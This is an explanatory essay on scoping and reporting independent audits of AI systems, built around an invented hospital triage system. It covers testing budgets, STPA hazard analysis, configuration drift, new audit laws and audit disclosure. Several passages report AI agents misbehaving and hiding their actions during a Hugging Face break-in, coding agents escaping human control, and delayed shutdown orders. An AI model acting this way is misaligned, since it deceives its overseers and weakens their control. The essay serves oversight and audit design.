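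These exchange rates may not hold outside the simulations. The researchers trained the fairness probes on 1,155 models whose gaps they already knew, and a real auditor rarely has even one such model. The small models had just five inputs each, and the developer in the second task cheated in only one way. The published trade-offs also use the best of the 64 runs for each combination, chosen by performance on the test cases. An auditor gets one run and doesn't know the answers, so the figures may overstate how well the probes would work in practice. But better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

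The lie detectors also generalised badly. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on new types. For one new type, the scores on two of the models were close to 0.5. More training data often made the scores on new types slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie. An auditor who bargained for more data because of the 0.99 score could therefore end up worse at catching lies nobody had anticipated.

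Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing together for each purpose. That would help the auditor in the hypothetical hospital more than a general right to "adequate access". The experiments don't include prices, though, so the auditor would still have to find out whether 2,900 more transcripts cost more than access to one hidden layer.

### Rare catastrophes and minimum coverage

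Suppose the developers of the invented hospital's system also supply other hospitals and update all their systems at once. A fault in the program that installs updates could leave 500 emergency patients waiting over one weekend. The auditor puts the chance of such a fault at 1 in 500, so the expected harm is one patient. This is less than the expected harm of 2.22 patients that remains for each tested component under the best plan, so the update program gets no testing time.

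A 1 in 500 chance of harming 500 patients and the certainty of harming one have the same expected number of patients harmed, so someone who cares only about that number might treat them as equal. But the harm to each patient may be greater when 500 are affected in one weekend, because they could overwhelm the doctors who would normally rescue those the system missed.

A bigger problem is that the estimate may be wrong. Nobody has seen 500 comparable update programs, and the true chance could as easily be 1 in 25. The expected harm would then be 20, as high as the connecting software's. The auditor would be unlikely to discover the mistake, having decided not to test the update program because of the low estimate.

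This gets worse when faults are hard to find, and the most dangerous ones may be the hardest, such as deliberate tampering that takes effect only when a trigger appears. If testing the update program worked ten times as slowly, the first day of testing would avert a tenth as much harm. The formula would then rank the program even lower, and the auditor would spend less time on it because its fault was well hidden.

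An audit can also have a high average detection rate and still miss some types of fault entirely. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an auditor appointed by a regulator and using independent tools, but reading logs that the provider could alter, would report an average of 46.5% of faults across four types. The rate was zero for two of those types, so someone who wanted to conceal a fault would choose one of them.

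Planning only for the worst case would go too far the other way. The update program would get all 20 days because it could cause the largest disaster, and the auditor would prevent harm to about one patient in expectation instead of 26. The auditor could instead give extra weight to large disasters, for example by counting each of the 500 patients three times. The program's weighted expected harm would then rise to 3, and it would get a little over a day. But that allocation depends on the weight chosen, and even triple weight would give the program no time if the auditor had put the chance of disaster at 1 in 2,000.

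A more robust remedy is minimum coverage, which gives every critical component some testing whatever its estimated chance of a fault. Components with a high risk achievement worth would qualify, since that measure assumes the component has already failed. Suppose the auditor reserves two days for the update program and divides the other 18 as before. If the 1 in 500 estimate is right, the total harm averted falls from 26.3 to 25.7 units. If the true chance is 1 in 25, the two days avert 6.6 units, while the harm averted by testing the other components falls by less than one unit. The minimum increases the total harm averted if the true chance is above about 1 in 170.

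ISA 610 offers a partial precedent for minimum coverage. It expects external auditors to do some direct testing wherever the risk is not low, however good the internal auditors are. But an auditor who trusted the 1 in 500 estimate might call the update program's risk low and not test it directly. Minimum coverage has to depend only on the consequences of failure, so that a low probability estimate can't exempt a component whose failure would be serious.

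Giving two days to each of ten critical components would use all 20 days of the budget and leave none for the components with the highest expected harm. The auditor could shorten the list by testing several components together or by asking for an independent check that makes one of them less critical. If the list is still too long, the budget is too small to support a conclusion about the whole system.

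An auditor might also meet a minimum stated only in days by reading documents for two days. It is better to name a question that the test must answer. For the update program, the auditor could install a deliberately broken update on a copy of the system, run an emergency patient's case through it, and see whether a doctor still gets the call and how long the developers take to restore the old version.

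## Checking, revising and reporting the scope

The invented hospital's auditor now has a ranked list of components and a plan for testing them. Both rest on judgement, and leaving out a dangerous component is a much worse mistake than dividing the days badly. The auditor should therefore spend a day or two checking the scope for mistakes before testing begins. The auditor also needs to know which later changes to the system would make the scope out of date, and what to do if the developers refuse access to some components.

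### A second ranking

The easiest check is to have someone else rank the same components, using the list, the thresholds for serious harm and the system's documents, but without seeing the first ranking. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem at companies whose AI agents write code for internal use. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation of its code tends to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code. Carlucci and colleagues think this happens even to careful reviewers, although they inferred it from public documents and did not measure it. Seeing the first ranking and its reasons would probably influence a second auditor in the same way.

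Partial agreement between the two rankings is weak evidence that either is right. If each auditor picked three of the hospital's seven components at random, they would still share at least two picks 37% of the time. They would share all three only about 3% of the time, but even complete agreement means little if both auditors have the same training and read the same documents. Two language models would be a poor pair of rankers because different models often make the same mistakes.

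Asking someone with a different job is therefore better. In the hypothetical hospital, the auditor ranked the nurse's screen near the bottom of the list, but an experienced triage nurse ranks it first. She explains that nurses watch the screen from across the room at night, and that urgent cases look like routine ones from there. Averaging the two ranks would put the screen in the middle without showing whether she is right. The auditor can check by looking at the screen from the same place at night.

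Disagreements about how much a harm matters should go back to the people who set the thresholds. If the auditor can't resolve a disagreement in time, the component should keep the higher of its two ranks.

### Working backwards from losses

Both rankers work from the same list, so both may miss a danger that doesn't belong to any one component. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that starts from the harm instead. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to safety researcher Leveson's accident model, in which most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

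*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) outlines the first three steps, and a full analysis adds a fourth:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask how giving it or failing to give it could be unsafe.
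4. Work out how each unsafe command could arise, and write a constraint that would prevent it.

In the invented hospital, the loss is harm to an emergency patient, and the hazard is that the patient is waiting and no doctor is on the way. The most important command is the call for a doctor. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | Example in the hospital |
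|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The emergency rule overlooks a danger sign |
| Given when not needed | False calls take doctors away from a real emergency |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The call waits behind 200 appointment reminders |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The call ends when a nurse opens the patient's record, though no doctor has answered |

The auditor compares these scenarios with the planned tests. The 300 emergency cases cover the first scenario, but no planned test covers the last. Testing the emergency rule, the connecting software and the screen separately would not reveal that failure, because the developers intended the call to stop when someone opened the record. The auditor adds a test that takes a few minutes. They start a call, open the record and check whether the pager keeps ringing.

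Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the method can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. He suggests using it to complement existing safety practices or to check what they cover.

Carlucci and colleagues applied it to an imaginary but typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. One loss was that people could no longer control that software, and one hazard was that the safeguards no longer matched what the agent could do. The three controllers in the control structure were the safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One unsafe command was an order to shut down the agent that came after it had done harm. The order might come late because the company's approval procedure was slow or because a warning sat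 in a queue, even if the shutdown mechanism passed every test.

They also looked for gaps in the controls that developers describe in public. They combined published safety frameworks, regulations and similar documents into one description of a typical developer, and found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points in it. For instance, the description named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. A company may have such a person without saying so. But an auditor who lists components by following data through the system could easily include the shutdown mechanism without noticing that nobody is responsible for using it.

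STPA is a limited check on the scope because, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, different analysts would plausibly find different hazards from the same documents. They had no internal data to confirm that their hazards occur, and they deliberately did not rank them. The method therefore adds things to test, but an auditor with a small budget still needs the earlier ranking to decide which to test first. Its main benefit is that the scenarios are written down, so a second person can see which ones have no test.

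An auditor might use a language model to draft the scenarios, as Carlucci and colleagues did for part of their analysis. Such tools can have hazards too, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one. The hazards include unlogged model calls, results that mix model versions, and guiding rules that change between runs. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis away from a weakness. An auditor can guard against much of this by recording the model version, the instructions and the exact system description for every run.

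### Random tests of what the scope leaves out

Another check is to test a few excluded components at random. Suppose a full inventory of the invented hospital's small programs, datasets and outside services leaves 40 components out of the scope, and four of them (10%) have serious faults. If the auditor tests five at random, the chance that all five are sound is:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

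The sample therefore includes at least one faulty component only about 43% of the time. The next table shows how that chance changes with the number of tests and the number of faulty components.

| Components tested | 1 of 40 faulty | 4 of 40 faulty | 20 of 40 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 98% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are correct only if testing a faulty component always reveals the fault. If it does so only 80% of the time, five tests reveal at least one of the four faulty components about 35% of the time.

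A clean sample of five therefore proves little. Even if 17 of the 40 components were faulty, the auditor would still have about a 5% chance of picking five sound ones. Or suppose the auditor starts with a 50% chance that four components are faulty and a 50% chance that none are. After five clean results, the chance that four are faulty falls only to 36%.

Random tests are better at showing that the method of choosing components was badly wrong. If half the exclusions are faulty, five tests will almost certainly reveal it. They are poor at finding a single dangerous component, so the auditor can't use them instead of minimum coverage for critical ones. As in group audits, unpredictable choices also discourage concealment, provided the auditor draws the sample after the developer submits the inventory.

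A fault in the sample of excluded components matters more than a clean result, because whatever misled the auditor about that component may have misled them about others. If the auditor excluded a translation service because few patients use it, and the service turns out to drop the word "not", the next step after repairing it is to reconsider everything else excluded for low use.

### When a change should reopen the scope

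A scope describes the system as it was when the auditor wrote the scope. Configuration drift is the growing difference between that system and the one in use. Carlucci and colleagues used a second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to explore how this drift could happen. Analysts use FRAM to look for ordinary variations in people's work that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination.

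Controls can drift gradually. Staff grant exceptions to access rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same review procedure while the amount of code to review grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them weaken the controls. Because these decisions respond to the same pressures, several safeguards can weaken together, which is a gradual common-cause failure. Drift can also be sudden, as when a company installs a new model overnight while the monitoring still uses settings chosen for the old one. These patterns come from public descriptions of how companies work, and nobody has yet shown how common they are.

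An auditor should reopen the scope if a change could add a component, raise a component's rank or make an earlier test result inapplicable. The next table shows what to examine first after each of five common changes.

| Change | What to examine |
|---|---|
| New tool for a model | What the model can now read or do, and what it now depends on |
| New prompt (a model's standing instructions) | Whether the output still contains what the next component needs |
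| New, altered or removed filter | Whether another component ranked lower because of the old filter |
| New supplier | Causes of failure it shares with other components, and test results that apply only to the old product |
| New use | Which people the system can now harm, and whether the test cases include them |

New uses are easy to miss because the software may not change. If the invented hospital starts using its triage system for children, the version number stays the same, but an auditor who tested the system only on adult cases has no evidence of how it performs on children.

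Someone also has to notice that a change has happened. The auditor could require the developers to report changes, but they may not consider a reworded prompt worth reporting. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of each file the hospital holds and check later whether it still matches. This doesn't work for a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, but the hospital can run the same 50 cases through it every month and look for differences in the answers.

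Regular retesting can find changes that nobody reports. If changes happen at random times, the next audit comes an average of six months after a change when audits are yearly, or about six weeks when they are quarterly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, recently announced a joint service with quarterly retesting. But six weeks is a long time in an emergency department, so the hospital's auditor needs both regular retests and a list of changes that trigger an immediate retest.

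Suppose the developers of the hospital's system give the language model a tool that searches old medical records, so that each summary can include the patient's history. They describe this as a minor improvement. The auditor adds the record search to the list and asks what happens if it fails. The language model waits for the search before it writes anything, so if the search stops responding, neither the risk model nor the emergency rule receives a summary. This failure alone can leave an emergency patient waiting, so the auditor puts the record search in the highest rank.

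Next, the auditor decides which earlier results still apply. The 3,000 test messages are still evidence about the connecting software, because the developers didn't change how it sends messages. The direct tests of the emergency rule still show how it handles the summaries the auditor wrote. But the 300 emergency cases produced summaries without medical histories, so the auditor has to run them again.

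Before the change, the emergency rule missed 30 of the 300 cases. It now misses 36 of the same 300, because it catches four it used to miss and misses ten it used to catch. A split at least that bad would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the count alone doesn't prove that the tool did harm. The auditor reads the ten new failures and finds that nine of the patients had long medical histories. The language model's summaries are limited to 100 words, and the history had left no room for the symptoms.

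The developers can fix both problems by having the system add the history after the language model has summarised the new notes, and stop the search after five seconds. A failed search can then no longer delay or shorten the summary. The history might still mislead the risk model, for example if it mentions panic attacks, but the patient would be left waiting only if the emergency rule also failed. The record search drops to the second rank, and the auditor reruns the 300 cases to check the repair.

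### When the audited company limits the scope

Developers can also restrict what an auditor examines. Under paragraph 21 of the revised ISA 600, an auditor must turn down a new engagement or withdraw from an existing one if restrictions by the group's managers would leave too little evidence to express any opinion on the accounts. If the law doesn't allow that, the auditor must do as much work as possible and then disclaim an opinion, which means stating publicly that there is not enough evidence to give one.

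The rule works in finance because many companies need an audit opinion and investors react badly to a disclaimer. Most AI developers don't yet need one, so if an auditor refuses a job, the developer can hire someone less strict or nobody. An AI auditor may reasonably accept a restricted job and draw a narrower conclusion. In the invented hospital example, if the supplier refuses to show its training data, the auditor can still report how the language model handled 300 sets of notes. But if the developers refuse access to the connecting software, where a fault can leave every emergency patient waiting, the auditor can't honestly give an opinion on whether the triage system is safe.

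The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 shows how restrictions can work in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses its terms. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. The seven agreed questions were mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

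The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and also withheld from its own researchers. OpenAI made redactions and allowed no more than thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

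With both the causes and the repairs out of scope, METR had no basis for an opinion on whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, and it did not give one. It answered the seven questions and listed what it had not examined, which is an honest way to handle a restricted scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months.

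The investigators also improved their scope during the investigation. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' activity, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. To check the new set for gaps, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A hospital auditor could do a similar check by tracing 100 random calls for a doctor back to the logs the developers supplied.

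METR also acknowledges a conflict that any invited investigator faces. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their wording and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the NTSB has after transport accidents. The commenter argued that if companies won't agree to that, legislators should consider requiring investigations of severe enough incidents.

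That proposal would depend heavily on how a law defined severity. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk.

### Who sets the scope under new laws

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

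The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the yearly auditor to check whether the company complies with the law's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework, and to assess the company's internal controls. The framework must cover ten matters, including risk thresholds, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use of its models. OpenAI's recent assessments do not include this kind of compliance check.

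But the company writes the framework and sets its thresholds, so it could choose weak ones, follow them perfectly and receive a good report. It also decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, although it has to publish how it decides this. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, so an auditor could do everything the law requires without looking at the kind of harm that matters in the invented hospital.

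The law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, but the law doesn't explicitly require a list of what the auditor left out.

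California's 2026 laws focus on the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which must have shown that they can assess AI risks and identify suitable ways to measure them, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to MLex (2026).

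The digest of SB 813 doesn't prescribe a scope. The agency has to convene working groups to identify standards, so more detailed rules may follow. An early version of the bill would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final digest no longer mentions this presumption. Its omission reduces the incentive to seek certification, but also the incentive to seek a certificate with a conveniently narrow scope.

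The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even less specific. Desai reports that it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. It doesn't define who may act as an assessor, how independent assessors must be or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection doesn't depend on her motives.

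The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues note that both the code and California's SB 53 cover loss of control over AI, but that neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two auditors could therefore agree that they must examine loss of control and still test different components. One might test whether a model tries to escape its restrictions, while the other tests how fast staff can shut it down.

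### Fixed scopes or auditors' discretion

The best argument for setting a minimum scope by law is that auditors have little bargaining power. A developer that can refuse an audit can also insist on removing the most awkward questions, and the auditor may accept because a restricted audit seems better than none. A legal minimum prevents developers from negotiating away the questions it covers. It also makes reports easier to compare, because readers know that every auditor examined at least the required topics.

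The case for letting auditors choose what to test is that legislators can't know where the next failure will occur. A law that listed the model, its training data and its filters would have missed the faulty test environment that four developers shared in 2026. A fixed list can also encourage auditors to do only what it requires, especially when a competitor offers to do that for less. And a long list written for OpenAI would waste most of a small hospital's audit budget.

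These arguments are about different parts of the scope, so a law can largely satisfy both. It can set the questions an audit must answer, the access the auditor receives and what the report must disclose, while the auditor chooses the components and tests. For example, a law might require every audit of a medical AI system to estimate how often the system delays emergency care, without specifying whether to test the language model or the connecting software. The auditor should be free to add questions but not to remove the required ones.

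A yearly audit also needs evidence about the months between audits. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators require regular figures on how well controls work, such as how long staff take to respond to an alarm and how many exceptions to access rules remain open. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details to a designated auditor in confidence, because publishing exact figures could help attackers.

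### Reporting what the audit left out

Readers can judge an audit only if they know its limits. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of information to publish with an evaluation, either as a separate document or inside the main report. An audit card covers six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

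Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between October 2023 and February 2025 on how much they disclosed, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores don't measure the quality of the tests, and many of the reports were developers' own accounts of their models. Still, readers of most of the reports couldn't have told whether a topic was missing because the evaluators thought it unimportant or because they had no access.

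That difference matters most when an auditor reports exclusions. The invented hospital's auditor might include these entries:

| Left out | Reason | What a failure could do | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics program | It cannot affect any patient's care | No material harm | Managers use its figures to set staffing |
| Language model's training data | The supplier refused access | Tampering could alter some summaries | The supplier releases a new version |
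| Nurse's screen, except urgent cases | The budget ran out | Ordinary patients could wait too long | The developers redesign the screen |

The first exclusion is based on evidence, so the auditor should say how they established that no patient's care depends on the program. The other two exclusions are gaps, and readers need to know who caused them. The hospital's board could close the third by paying for more audit days, but to close the second it would have to negotiate with the supplier or find another one. The last column lists what Staufer and colleagues call obsolescence criteria, the changes after which readers should stop relying on a result.

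The auditor should state the important gaps next to the main conclusion, because listing them in an appendix will do little to stop readers from treating a narrow result as approval of the whole system. The hospital's report could begin: "In 300 simulated emergencies, we measured how often the system failed to call a doctor. We could not examine the language model's training data, so we cannot rule out tampering."

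Redactions can hide what an audit excluded as well as what it found. On the first page of its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The hospital's auditor could make a similar statement and add how many excluded components the developers asked to keep secret, and whether any of them could leave an emergency patient waiting.
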